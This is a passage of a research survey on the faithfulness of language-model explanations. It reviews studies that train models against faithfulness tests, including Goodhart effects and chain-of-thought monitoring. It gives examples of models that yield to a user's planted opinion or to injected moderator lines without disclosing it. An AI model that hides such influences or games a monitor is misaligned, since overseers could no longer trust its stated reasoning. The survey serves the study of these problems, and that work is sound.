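| Spotting sarcasm | −0.4 / +0.8 | +3.9 / +10.9 |
| Logical expressions | −0.8 / −3.2 | +0.2 / +2.3 |
| Judgements about causes | −1.7 / −0.7 | −1.3 / −0.4 |
| School mathematics | +7.3 / −4.8 | −0.3 / −38.3 |

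Over all six tasks, the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one point under either test, and the least faithful lowered it by about four. But mathematics dominates the average for the rewriting test. On the other five tasks, the least faithful explanations by that test raised accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for the most faithful. The choice of test can also greatly change the result for a single model. On mathematics, Mistral's accuracy fell by 6 points when the examples were chosen by the average score and by 41 points when they were chosen by the rewriting test.

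These results show how useful the explanations are in a prompt, but an explanation can be faithful without being useful there. Calling these explanations faithful is also a problem, because they give reasons for answers that the model didn't originally choose. The researchers picked examples that the model had got wrong and had it write new explanations for the correct labels.

### Training on one test and measuring the others

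Differences between tests become more important once a developer uses one of them as a target. Suppose a test's score is the sum of an explanation's real faithfulness, f, and something irrelevant, e, such as a habit of repeating the input. Suppose also that f and e are independent and normally distributed. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of several explanations, the share of the improvement that is real will be, on average,

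Var(f) / (Var(f) + Var(e)).

If f has a standard deviation of 1 and e has a standard deviation of 2, the share is one-fifth. The best of five explanations would then score about 2.6 above the average but be only about 0.5 more faithful. A model trained on such choices learns to increase both f and e, and e may be much easier to increase. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Scores on a second test with different weaknesses would rise only by the gain in faithfulness, so it helps to check any improvement on a test that wasn't used in training. The check fails if both tests share a weakness.

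Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, did this systematically with a framework called FaithMATE. For each multiple-choice question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them on one test, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring. They then trained the model either to imitate the best ones or by direct preference optimisation, which uses both. Preference optimisation minimises

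−log σ( β · [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] ),

where w is the preferred text, l is the rejected one, p and p₀ are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to each, σ is the logistic function, and β is a setting. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The tests included CC-SHAP and the four that tamper with the chain of thought. Another test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. The score is the share of steps for which the answer changes. The researchers used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on science and one on logic.

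Training on one of the four tampering tests improved another of them in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. If training had pushed the other scores up or down at random, the expected number would be 36. The scores for Llama 3.1 on the science questions show how irregular the effects were. For the first three tests, higher is better, and for paraphrasing the ideal is 0:

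| Trained on | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

The model trained on filler tokens did better on early answering than the model trained for early answering. The model trained for early answering did better on paraphrasing than the model trained for paraphrasing. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse, as it did in 8 of 12 cases across models and datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two tests conflict, because the added-mistakes test rewards a model whose answer changes when its reasoning changes, while the paraphrasing test rewards a model whose answer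 stays the same when the wording changes.

The unlearning test was a better training target. Training on it improved scores on the tampering tests and CC-SHAP in 24 of 30 cases on science and 23 of 25 on logic, after the researchers left out one failed training run. Training on a tampering test also improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. But the improvements were small. The largest average gain in the unlearning score from training on another test was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning test directly.

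Sun and colleagues obtained much larger gains by adding the weight changes from two separate training runs to a model. Combining the early-answering and filler-token runs raised both scores to about 0.38 but lowered the paraphrasing score to −0.040, worse than before any training. The model's answers depended much more on whether the written reasoning was present. The reasoning may therefore be a better record of the decision, although a model can also depend heavily on an argument it has made up.

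In one of their examples of a typical improvement, Qwen was asked for a good way to improve health. It correctly chose a spa trip but wrote that such trips might not do much for general health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip means rest, which the question had described as healthy. The new explanation is a sensible argument for the correct answer, but that isn't evidence of how the model found it.

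Average accuracy on the science questions also rose, by 6% to 8%, so the training had changed the decisions as well as the explanations. A higher faithfulness score can come from explanations that fit the old decisions better or from new decisions that fit the explanations. An operator who has to justify decisions a classifier has already made can use only the first.

### Training explanations to depend on the same words as the answer

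Admoni and colleagues separated the two kinds in their work on word contributions. A model explained each of its answers five times, and for preference training they paired the explanation whose word contributions best matched the answer's with the one whose contributions matched worst. They then tested the trained model in two ways, first having it only explain the original model's decisions, and then having it both make and explain the decisions.

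These are the average rank correlations for Llama 3.1 on commonsense questions, with LIME as the attribution method:

| Training | Original model decides, trained model explains | Trained model does both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Preference training | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Imitating the best explanations | 0.114 | 0.107 |

Preference training produced a modest gain both when the trained model made and explained the decisions and when it only explained the original model's decisions, so most of the gain didn't depend on changing the decisions. With a smaller Llama model, though, the correlation rose from 0.225 to 0.247 when the trained model did both, but only to 0.227 when the original model made the decisions. A Qwen model barely improved. Imitation made the explanations worse, perhaps because a model trained only on good examples can't learn which of their features made them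 good. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5% in either direction.

The gains carried over to new questions mainly when the trained model both made the decisions and explained them. On CODAH, a dataset not used in training, this setup raised the larger Llama model's correlation from 0.195 to about 0.216, but the correlation fell to 0.183 or 0.188 when the original model made the decisions.

The gains mostly did not carry over to other ways of measuring word contributions. A model trained with LIME improved when measured with LIME, but mostly not when measured with layer integrated gradients or Shapley values. Training with gradients had the same limitation. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance. They also argue that the models weren't exploiting quirks of one method, because training used only rank correlation and cosine similarity improved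 too. This evidence is weak because both measures use the same word scores, so any quirk in those scores would affect both.

Admoni and colleagues also compared LIME with gradients on 10,880 questions. The two methods chose the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their agreement on the top three was about 0.6. Two random rankings would share the top choice one time in five and, on average, three-fifths of the top three, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. If the methods agree no better than chance about which explanation is best, there is no reason to expect a model trained on one method's choices to improve when measured by the other.

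### Putting important words into the explanation

Another approach gives the generator the words that mattered and has it use them in the explanation. Sun's thesis includes two methods of this kind. G-TEx, from 2025, extracts a highlight and encodes it with a graph neural network, which processes items together with the links between them, and the result guides the generator as it writes. CLUE, from 2026, uses highlights in explanations of how certain a fact-checking model is. Researchers can test a highlight by deleting it, so the explanation starts from something they can check. As with narrated explanations, it can still misstate how the words affected the decision.

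G-TEx requires changes to the model's architecture and additional training. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, do without either. Their model first answers and explains its answer. It then receives feedback and revises the explanation, for up to three rounds:

eʳ = M(x, y, eʳ⁻¹, feedback),

where M is the model, x is the input, y is the answer, and eʳ is the explanation after round r. The answer stays the same throughout, so any improvement must come from the explanation. The feedback is either a general critique that the model writes of its own explanation or a list of the five input words that mattered most for the answer. The researchers got these words from attention weights, from integrated gradients, or by asking the model.

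On the insertion test, the average failure rate for four models on three datasets fell as follows:

| Explanation | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| First version | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 sampled explanations | 49.7% |
| Revised after a general critique | 47.6% |
| Revised with words named by the model | 37.2% |
| Revised with words from integrated gradients | 36.3% |
| Revised with words from attention weights | 36.0% |

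This is a large gain for a method without training, but the feedback closely matches what the test measures. The test checks whether the explanation contains a particular word, and the feedback is to include more words from the input. If an input had 20 words and each revision added five of them at random, a quarter of the missing words would appear by chance, and the failure rate would fall from 55% to 41%. Explanations also got longer with every round. The general critiques lengthened them most and helped least, so length alone doesn't explain the gain, but the extra words from the input might.

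Wang and Atanasova take the good result for words named by the model as a sign that models can identify which words affect their predictions. But the failure rate was almost the same for all three sources of words, which is also what one would expect if the choice of words made little difference. The correlational version of the test would help to settle this, because it gives no credit to explanations that mention words without regard to their effect on the prediction. Wang and Atanasova used only the original insertion test, which they list as a limitation.

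They also compare their best results with G-TEx's on the same test:

| Dataset | G-TEx | Self-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 87.2% | 44.4% |
| ECQA | 43.4% | 24.3% |
| e-SNLI | 33.3% | 18.2% |

They caution that the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the inserted words and the data may differ. The comparison also lacks figures for G-TEx's generator without highlights, so it doesn't show how much the highlights contribute.

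### Training explanations to predict other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the simulatability test into a training signal. Their main experiments use planted cues and have five steps:

1. Add a cue to a two-option question, such as the user's opinion about the answer.
2. Have the model answer the question with the cue, after a chain of thought, and also without it.
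3. Show the first chain of thought to a second language model, the simulator, which predicts the answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its chain of thought to say that the cue influenced it, and try again up to ten times.
5. Train the model to make the successful texts more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

A model could pass by blaming the cue every time, so the score combines two rates:

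G = √(recall × specificity).

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator identifies from the chain of thought, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. For gpt-oss-120b on pairs of sentences, training raised recall from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. If that rate were exactly 3%, G would rise from 0.34 to 0.92. Across four datasets, the gains were between 31 and 48 points. Training also beat the best prompts, including one that described the test to the model, by 25 points or more.

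In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the user's opinion, called the act minor and answered "no", without stating that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." This is correct about the opinion's influence, since the model answered "yes" when the opinion was left out. The rest of the text is less certain to be accurate, because the procedure selected rewritten texts that allowed the simulator to predict an answer, and a text can do that without describing how the model reached its own.

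Hase and Potts checked whether the gains extended beyond the training data. On six kinds of cue that the training hadn't included, the largest Qwen model's score rose from 35 to 70. A smaller gpt-oss model trained on one set of questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three others. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points. All these checks use a simulator's predictions, so they show that the trained models acknowledge cues in new cases too, but not that their explanations would do better on CC-SHAP or the unlearning test.

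The gains were much smaller when the simulator had to predict answers to related questions instead of the same question without a cue. Accuracy improved by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from the answers becoming more predictable, not from the chain of thought becoming more informative. Hase and Potts trained separate models for the two settings because training for one didn't help with the other.

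This kind of training also conflicts with OpenAI's reason for not training on the chain of thought, which was to keep it useful for monitoring. Hase and Potts reward admissions rather than innocent-looking text, which is a better incentive. But once a developer has trained a model to satisfy one monitor, that monitor's approval is no longer independent evidence, and the developer needs another test that wasn't used in training.

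The training taught models to disclose the influence of planted cues that favour an answer, but hardly helped with planted cues that count against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The largest Qwen model's score rose from 34 to 72 on cues favouring an answer, but only from 53 to 57 on cues against one. A moderation model trained this way might disclose that it followed a line reading "a moderator has already approved this", but not that it followed one reading "a moderator has ruled out harassment".
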